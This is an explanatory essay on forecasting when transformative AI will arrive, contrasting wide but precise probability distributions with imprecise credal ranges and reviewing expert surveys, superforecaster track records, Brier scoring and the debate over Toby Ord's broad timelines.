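# Representing deep uncertainty about transformative AI without precise probabilities

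## Timelines, takeoff and the difference between a wide forecast and an imprecise one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, yet governments, AI companies and charitable funders have to make plans that depend on the date. Forecasters usually give them a single probability, such as a 20% chance by 2030, or a curve that gives the chance for every year. Some philosophers, statisticians and economists think such forecasts often claim more knowledge than the evidence supports, and they have developed forecasts that leave the probability itself partly open. Others think one carefully made probability is all a planner needs. Following this dispute requires some definitions and an understanding that a forecaster can be very unsure of the date and still give precise probabilities.

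### What the forecasts are about

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most readers underestimated how large a change this definition describes. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser attributes this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually denotes a much smaller change. To show the scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did.

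Even with the scale fixed, people use different thresholds. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change comparable to the industrial revolution. In *Broad Timelines*, an early 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord offers some markers: AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Many other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, which might exist for years before the world looks very different.

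*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates three stages that these terms tend to blur. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people use it widely, and then it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The wording of a question can also change forecasts greatly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the paper cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

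A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the growth in capability after AI systems reach roughly human level, and the argument about it is mostly an argument about speed. There are several ways to clock it:

- Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, counts the time from human-level AI to AI that substantially exceeds people in virtually every domain. Minutes to days is fast, months to years moderate, decades to centuries slow.
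- The AI researcher Paul Christiano looks at the economy. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which would still be extraordinary growth by historical standards.
- Tom Davidson, in work for Open Philanthropy, measures the gap between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them.

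The measures can give different results. If capabilities advance rapidly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys the systems, takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure, but the economic statistics show nothing unusual. Forecasters therefore need to specify how they are measuring takeoff, as they do with the threshold for a timeline.

### One probability for every date

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a person uses in making decisions. A probability distribution spreads a total of 1 over all the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the rule that if two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who gives 0.20 to arrival by the end of 2030 and 0.35 to arrival in the following decade thereby gives 0.55 to arrival by the end of 2040 and 0.45 to later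 arrival or none, even if they never considered either figure. The median of a timeline is the year by which the accumulated probability reaches one half.

Probabilities bear on decisions through expected value. To find the expected value of an option, multiply its value in each outcome by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. In symbols,

E(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω),

where ω stands for an outcome, p(ω) for its probability and f(ω) for what the option is worth if ω happens. Ord uses this to decide whether a book about AI is still worth writing. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worth V when it comes out in time and nothing when it comes too late, its expected value is 0.8 × V + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8V. The danger of being overtaken costs the project a fifth of its value, which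 is a good deal less than the phrase "it might all be over by then" suggests.

Real timelines spread the probability very broadly. Ord's main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those who expect AI to advance quickly. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Divided by US presidential term, the forecast gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to all later terms. Ord thinks a sensible policy maker who had this explained to them would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that this would be a pretty good summary.

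It would summarize the date fairly but the probabilities poorly, because Kokotajlo has put a number on each of those terms.

### A line and a band

A precise forecast can be plotted as a single line showing the probability that transformative AI has arrived by each year. The line rises steeply around a particular date if the forecaster feels sure of it, and gradually over many decades if the forecaster feels unsure. People call the gradual kind a wide or broad forecast, but it still gives exactly one probability for each year.

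An imprecise forecast gives a range of probabilities for each date. For 2030, the range might run from 0.05 to 0.50, and the forecaster declines to say which value within it is right, perhaps because the evidence doesn't favour one over another. The idea dates back at least to 1921, when John Maynard Keynes argued, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, that no exercise of practical judgment can give a numerical value to the probability of every argument.

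Marbles make the same point without the dates. Suppose an urn holds ninety marbles, numbered 1 to 90. Nobody can guess which will come out, so the forecast is as wide as it could be, and it is also exact: 1 in 90 for each. Now take an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. It holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in some unknown proportion. Only three colours can come out, yet the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The numbered urn calls for a wide forecast and Ellsberg's urn for an imprecise one. (Red, in Ellsberg's urn, still has a probability of exactly 1/3. Imprecision about some outcomes need not spread to all of them.)

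Much of the confusion between wide and imprecise forecasts comes from the word "interval". Kokotajlo's 80% interval is a range of dates with a single probability, whereas an imprecise forecast gives a range of probabilities for a single date. A forecaster can therefore give a very wide range of dates and still be using precise probabilities.

A range of probabilities is ambiguous. Someone who answers "20 to 30%" may have a definite credence but be unable to identify it more precisely by introspection, or they may have no definite credence at all. The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing these cases and thought the second more interesting. The distinction matters in practice because patient questioning can uncover a more precise credence only if the person has one. A forecaster who keeps pressing will get an answer either way, and cannot tell from the answer whether the person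 had a definite credence.

Economists use "risk" for cases where the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as with a fair die, and "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, for cases where they are not. The Stanford entry distinguishes risk from ambiguity in nearly the same way, but counts a prospect as ambiguous even if its probabilities are partly known. Ambiguity therefore better describes the situation of a forecaster who has some evidence about AI but not enough to settle on a number.

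Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put in it. AI timelines look like a clear case. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so they would still disagree even if everyone adopted one definition of AGI. But calling timelines deeply uncertain does not settle how to respond. Ord also describes them this way, and in the Forethought essay recommends a single broad distribution, arguing that when so many informed people disagree, nobody should confine their credence to a narrow range of years. This argument supports a wider distribution, but it does not address whether to replace the single distribution with a set of distributions.

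### Three forecasters

A small example is enough to keep the two apart, and to try out everything that follows. Divide the future into three outcomes. EARLY means that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, MIDDLE that it arrives from 2031 to 2040, and LATE that it arrives after 2040 or never. Three forecasters, who all have the same threshold in mind, give these probabilities:

| | EARLY (by the end of 2030) | MIDDLE (2031 to 2040) | LATE (after 2040 or never) |
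|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster one | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Forecaster two | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Forecaster three | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The forecasters and their numbers are invented, but they lie within the range of published views. Forecaster one is close to the Kokotajlo distribution above, which has a median of 2030, and now looks a little cautious beside it. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians of Kokotajlo and a colleague about a year and a half earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again, explicitly assuming that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has expressed a more extreme view than Kokotajlo's. He said in early 2025 that AI systems resembling a new country of highly intelligent people would almost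 certainly arrive no later than 2030.

Forecaster two resembles Ord, who gives a median of 2038 as well as the 1 in 5 chance within five years. Ord was still arguing for broad timelines in July 2026, in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), which describes transformative AI as likely a decade away.

Forecaster three's late timeline is similar to that of the median expert in a recent survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when most members of an expert panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks of every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave such agreement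 an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 0.20 by 2039, though this is rough because medians from separate questions need not belong to the same person. Forecaster three, with 0.30 by the end of 2040, is if anything slightly more bullish. These published forecasts have different thresholds and assumptions, so they show little more than that the invented numbers are reasonable.

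Each of the three forecasters gives precise probabilities. Imprecision enters only when a fourth person, such as a funder or an official, reads all three forecasts and has no good reason to pick one. The usual approach is to average them. Equal weights give 0.25 for EARLY, 0.30 for MIDDLE and 0.45 for LATE, which is a wide forecast but still a precise one. Ord suggests something similar for three real experts, and thinks one could do a lot worse. But averaging hides how much the forecasters disagree. They gave EARLY 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, and the average would have been the same if all three had said 0.25. The alternative is to keep the forecasts separate and say that the probability of EARLY is somewhere from 0.05 to 0.50.

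Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the outcome is EARLY. If the fourth person adopts the average forecast and cares only about expected value, they will value the ticket at $25, buy it for less, sell it for more, and be indifferent at exactly $25. If they keep the forecasts separate, they can say that the ticket is a bargain below $5, since even forecaster three would buy it, and overpriced above $50, since even forecaster one would sell it. Between those prices, the three forecasters disagree and the fourth person has no settled preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is different from indifference. If the price falls from $25 to $24, an indifferent buyer will now want the ticket, while an undecided one may be just as undecided as before. Philosophers dispute whether a rational person may stay undecided in this way, and anyone who must act will still have to decide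 what to do about the ticket.

There are three main alternatives to a single probability distribution. A credal set contains every distribution that the evidence permits, without combining them into one. A belief function gives weight to groups of outcomes as well as to single ones, so evidence for arrival "by 2040" can support EARLY and MIDDLE together without being divided between them. Potential surprise, proposed by the economist G. L. S. Shackle, grades each outcome by how surprised a person would be if it happened, from not at all surprised to as surprised as they would be by something impossible. EARLY, MIDDLE and LATE can therefore all be wholly unsurprising at once.

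## What expert surveys and superforecasters report, and how accurate they have been

The three forecasters in the example each had a complete row of probabilities, but real experts rarely do. A typical survey respondent gives three numbers, and the researchers turn thousands of such answers into the single curve that newspapers report. How they do this can move the headline date by decades.

### From three answers to a curve

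The research group AI Impacts runs the largest survey of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the autumn 2023 round, which received answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. About 15% of those contacted took part, which is fairly normal for an expert survey of that size.

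Each respondent got one of two kinds of question about when AI would reach a milestone. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability of this happening within, say, 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities version, they gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both versions produced three points on each respondent's timeline.

To get the rest of the timeline, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 1. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three points exactly and may misstate what the person said. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%, reducing the chance of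 a later date from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. However, such distortions make little difference to the combined result.

The method of combining the curves matters more. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, but they could have taken the median, or the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). For EARLY, the three forecasters' probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 have a mean of 0.25 and a median of 0.20, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 0.19.

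The ordinary mean and the odds method differ more when one forecaster is nearly certain. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts at 1% and 10% with a pair at 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary mean hardly changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, whereas the odds method drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. That larger drop is desirable only if the person who said 0.1% had good grounds for it. The odds method fails in this survey because so many of the fitted curves are practically 0 or 1 in any given year that the combined answer is pushed to 0 or 1 too. Adamczewski prefers the median, but with "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean.

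### One survey, several dates

Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence. The pooled forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved to 2047 in a little over a year.

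Other respondents forecast full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their pooled forecast reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116. This is very odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. Slow adoption can't explain the gap if respondents followed the instructions, which for both questions were to consider only what was feasible.

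Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. Respondents to the occupations question had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and picturing specific jobs may make automation seem further off. The gap of more than sixty years has appeared in every round that Grace and colleagues report. Adamczewski found that 2047 gets far more publicity than 2116 and recommends combining the two questions, which gives a 50% date of 2073 with median pooling.

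Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are given fixed years or fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents given fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and those given fixed years reached it after 34, which is 2040 or 2057 counting from 2023. In the running example, a change of format would move the median from the end of MIDDLE well into LATE. The same difference appears in the unprocessed answers, where the median answer was 20 years when respondents were asked how long until an even chance, but 30% when they were asked for the chance within 20 years.

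People were randomly assigned to the two formats, so the groups should have held similar views. The survey results average the formats because nobody knows which is more accurate. The effect of the format is also some evidence that many respondents had no definite credence about the date until they were asked for one. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) used a third method, asking people how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human level while they had worked in it, and projecting that rate forwards. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the answer for tasks and far from the answer for occupations.

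Pooling forecasts hides how much the respondents disagree. When Adamczewski combined the tasks and occupations questions, the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter of the experts gave it less than 1% and another quarter more than 60%. On the occupations question alone, the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 fall into two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so an average in the middle is close to few respondents' forecasts. Respondents may not realise how much they disagree. Of those Grace and colleagues asked, 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date, and only 10% said "a lot".

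The narrow band around the 2023 curve in the published graph shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. The band is narrower than in 2022 because more people answered, but readers could mistake this for growing agreement.

### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it describes as collecting monthly forecasts over three years from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They provide a check on the experts, who know about AI but may have no particular skill at forecasting. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

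The June 2026 update, whose median expert resembles forecaster three, also gives median dates for AGI. The experts' median is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. These dates all assume that the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups thought 80% likely. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the later 2050s.

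That is later than the researcher survey's 2047, although LEAP's definition of AGI is less demanding and, for example, leaves out physical work. The LEAP question is also about what a panel will agree on, and opinion could lag behind the technology. Questions about other people's future judgments are easy to misread. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its launch report after an error involving one.

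The same update includes a forecast closer to the definition of transformative AI. Panelists rated AI's impact by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts, on average, gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Adding levels 9 and 10 gives about a one in three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures, after raising their estimates about twice as much as the experts had since the previous summer.

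In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and roughly half from disagreement between experts. A pooled curve combines the two, so a reader who sees only that curve can't tell how much of its width comes from each.

### Marking a forecast

Once the outcome of a question is known, the usual way to mark a forecast is a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

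B = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Low scores are good. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 1. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

For EARLY, forecaster one scores 0.25, forecaster two 0.64 and forecaster three 0.90 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030. If it doesn't, forecaster one still scores 0.25, but forecaster two scores 0.04 and forecaster three 0.0025.

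The score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is q and they report p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term penalizes reporting a p other than q, and it is zero only when p equals q. Forecaster two, whose credence is 0.20, expects to score 0.16 by reporting 0.20 and 0.25 by reporting 0.50. The formula requires a single p, so a band such as 0.05 to 0.50 has to be scored another way.

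One event can't show which of the three forecasts best, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Comparing them takes many resolved questions, and questions about transformative AI may stay open for decades. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. For now, the best available test is how well the same sorts of people have done on shorter-term questions about AI.

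### The record on AI

The most careful test comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and Hadshar describes how they worked through four stages, with rewards both for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. These included questions on four AI benchmarks. Three were standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and the fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

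| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the Olympiad forecasts score about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score. Yet over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters seem simply to have been more sceptical about technology in general, which made them more accurate than the experts on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

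Two more results make it harder to get trustworthy timelines by choosing the right forecasters. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but this still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Also, people who were accurate in the short run had no consistent view of the long-run risks, so selecting the best scorers would not have produced a distinctive forecast for 2100.

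A 2025 survey by the AI Digest went rather better, with a more enthusiastic crowd. Most of the 421 participants came through social media and a newsletter, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
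| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The participants forecast benchmark results well but were much less accurate about the wider world. Although they were unusually bullish, they predicted only about half the actual revenue, and they overestimated how worried the public would be. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so accuracy was again little help in deciding whose timeline to believe.

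Some of LEAP's forecasts can now be checked. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to reach 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that a new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of fifteen. In spring 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to finish, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. A model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey had closed.

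The biggest miss was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, before AI could solve a problem of that kind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* confirms that the group repeated the survey in 2024. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, more than 1,000 researchers took part that December, and their median was about 2054, if anything later than before. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds.

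In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16 on the question as worded. But the event came about a year after the survey and fourteen years before the deadline. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would imply only about 6% for the first year. Scoring a question with a single distant deadline can't distinguish a good forecast of the date from a poor one that falls on the right side of the deadline.

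In October 2026, Todd, a writer and LEAP panel member, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. Todd also gave a 7% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2027.

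These forecasts are one person's selection, and some are informal. The misses also aren't independent, and a dozen benchmarks that all beat expectations for the same reason are closer to one surprise than to twelve. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did, so everyone who had predicted a slowdown was wrong about many things at once.

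Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, made detailed predictions for 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Moving every timeline earlier would be too simple a correction, because forecasters were mostly wrong about what AI can do, and a forecast of transformative AI also depends on how quickly the world changes in response.

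### What rounding costs

Forecasters have a better record outside AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

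A crowd's forecasts can be right on average even if the exact numbers mean little. People who say 22% and people who say 43% may both just mean "unlikely". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues, 2018) tested this by taking 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015, making them vaguer, and scoring them again.

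One of the vaguer scales was the official seven-step scale for American intelligence analysts. Its "unlikely" step covers 20% to 45%, so replacing each forecast in that step with the midpoint turns both 22% and 43% into 32.5%. If the original numbers were well founded, the formula above implies that this rounding worsens the Brier score by the square of the distance moved, which for the 22% forecast is (0.325 − 0.22)², or about 0.011. But if the digits were noise, rounding them off should not worsen the score and might even improve it.

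Friedman and colleagues found that vaguer forecasts were consistently less accurate, and that superforecasters, whose exact numbers contained the most real information, lost the most accuracy. Neither very high or very low probabilities nor the choice of scoring rule explained the result. It held for the longer-range forecasts in the tournament as well as the short-range ones.

However, even these longer-range forecasts covered short periods. The participants answered questions such as whether a leader would lose office or a country would test a missile by a given date, and most questions closed within a year. They had hundreds of such questions to practise on and found out fairly soon how they had done. Nobody forecasting the arrival of transformative AI has had that kind of practice, so it is doubtful how far the result applies to a probability for 2040.

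## Deciding whether one probability distribution is enough

Anyone can give a probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2040, even without a track record to support it. Ord thinks forecasters should give such probabilities, and that a single distribution is enough as long as it is broad. Some philosophers prefer a range of probabilities for each date. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore some of these probabilities.

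### The case for one broad distribution

Ord's essay for Forethought starts from disagreement among experts. Suppose a forecaster is sure that transformative AI is only a few years away, while an equally able and well-informed colleague expects to wait twenty. To stay sure, the forecaster has to believe that the colleague is almost certainly mistaken. But when two people are equally able, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. Experts on AI also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no one person is well placed to judge.

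If forecaster one in the running example came to see the other two as equals, they would weight the three views equally, and their probability of EARLY would fall from 0.50 to 0.25.

Individual experts are very unsure too. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other well-known forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three probability distributions had an early peak and a long tail, and overlapped a good deal. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo had moved his dates later and Erdil had moved his earlier. Ord also cites a 2023 summary of leading forecasts in which every 80% range was at least fifty years wide.

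Ord's distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. This leaves a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century or never comes. Kokotajlo's distribution is narrower but has the same lopsided shape. Ord suspects that people with "short" and "long" timelines are often describing different parts of one distribution. Some stress that AI could transform the world within a few years and others that it will more likely take ten or twenty, and both statements are true on Ord's distribution.

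A single distribution also lets a planner calculate the expected value of any project. The difficulty is the step from disagreement to equal weights. Ord's argument works well if there is evidence that the experts are equally reliable. But people may also give them equal weights simply because they can't tell who is more reliable, which is much weaker support for a figure of 0.25.

### When the evidence does not support a number

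The philosopher James Joyce argues that credences should reflect how much evidence there is and how specific it is, as well as which way it points. For example, one coin might have landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, while another has never been tossed and comes from a mint that makes coins with every kind of bias, in unknown proportions. A person with precise credences will probably give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, despite knowing a lot about the first and almost nothing about the second.

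Defenders of precise credences reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. If both coins land heads three more times in a row, a standard calculation that initially treats every bias as equally likely puts the probability of heads on the next toss at about 0.501 for the first coin and 0.8 for the second. So a forecaster can give one probability and add how easily it might change. Timelines are more like the second coin. Ord notes that the average forecast of the time until AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years.

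Joyce objects that treating every bias as equally likely is a very specific opinion. It implies, for example, that the chance of fewer than 17 heads in a hundred tosses of the second coin is exactly 17/101, slightly higher than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Someone who knows so little about the coin has no grounds for such a precise judgment. Joyce would instead keep every distribution that the evidence doesn't rule out.

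The same thing happens with dates. Suppose a fixed amount of research remains before transformative AI, and that research would take 5 years at the fastest plausible pace and 20 at the slowest. If a forecaster spreads their probability evenly over the possible arrival dates, the chance of arrival within 10 years is 1/3. If they spread it evenly over the possible speeds of research, the chance is 2/3. The forecaster is equally ignorant in both cases, but the probability doubles because they spread it evenly over speeds instead of dates.

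They could take the midpoint, 1/2, but that answer depends on having considered only those two descriptions. Proponents of imprecise credences see no need to pick a number. They think "none of these" can be the right answer to the question of whether arrival by 2040 is more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not.

### The argument over AI 2027

This argument came up in 2025 in an online discussion of the *AI 2027* forecasts, and both sides made concessions. One critic complained that the forecasts relied on intuitive estimates of something unprecedented. Forecasters get almost no feedback on such estimates, and experts keep disagreeing about them. The critic objected to the central estimates, which seemed more definite than anyone's intuition could justify, but not to the width of the distributions.

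Another participant thought this was an objection to forecasting anything unprecedented, and pointed out that forecasters had coped reasonably well with increasingly unusual events. This participant also thought that someone who refuses to give a median hasn't given a probability, just as a range of numbers isn't a number. The critic agreed that being unprecedented is a matter of degree, and proposed widening the range of probabilities as events become more unusual. People could still rule things out on this view. For instance, the critic was willing to reject a median of 2060 because AI was progressing so fast.

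One of the *AI 2027* forecasters then agreed that nobody could estimate the numbers precisely and that experts would keep disagreeing, but still thought the models worth publishing because they set out the forecasters' reasoning openly. The critic also valued that openness, but replied that publishing ranges would be more open still. The two may have partly misunderstood each other. The critic suspected that the forecaster, in admitting to imprecision, might have meant only that the distribution was wide.

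One drawback of publishing ranges is that they widen as a model combines them. Suppose the chance that developers have enough computing power by 2040 is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the chance that this is enough for transformative AI is between 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying the low ends and then the high ends gives a chance of arrival between 0.12 and 0.81. If further research fixed the first figure at 0.8, the answer would still run from 0.16 to 0.72. A model with a dozen such inputs could easily produce a range too wide to be useful. The critic could fairly reply that the evidence is that poor, but a planner might prefer a rough number to a range that gives no guidance.

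### Superforecasters, weights and endpoints

Adam Elga argues that people with imprecise credences will turn down a guaranteed profit. His argument depends on how they choose between bets, whereas three other objections are about the credences themselves.

One argument for precise probabilities is that rounding superforecasters' estimates in a geopolitical forecasting tournament made them less accurate, so using a range seems to throw information away. But giving a range isn't the same as rounding to its midpoint or picking a number from it at random. The tournament also shows only that forecasters can be precise to a certain degree about certain subjects. Philip Tetlock, who studied superforecasters, wrote in *Superforecasting* that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had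 fallen towards chance by about five years ahead.

Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal, which is also discouraging. Their general record supports using exact probabilities for a benchmark result next year, but it gives little reason to insist on 0.25 rather than 0.35 for 2040.

Another objection is that some of the distributions in a set are surely more plausible than others, so a forecaster should weight them and take the average. In the running example, the probability of EARLY is then

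P(EARLY) = 0.50w₁ + 0.20w₂ + 0.05w₃,

where the w's are the weights on the three forecasters and add up to 1. These are called second-order weights because they are weights on probabilities. Equal weights give 0.25. Putting half the weight on forecaster one, and a quarter on each of the others, gives 0.31. Putting half on forecaster three instead gives 0.20.

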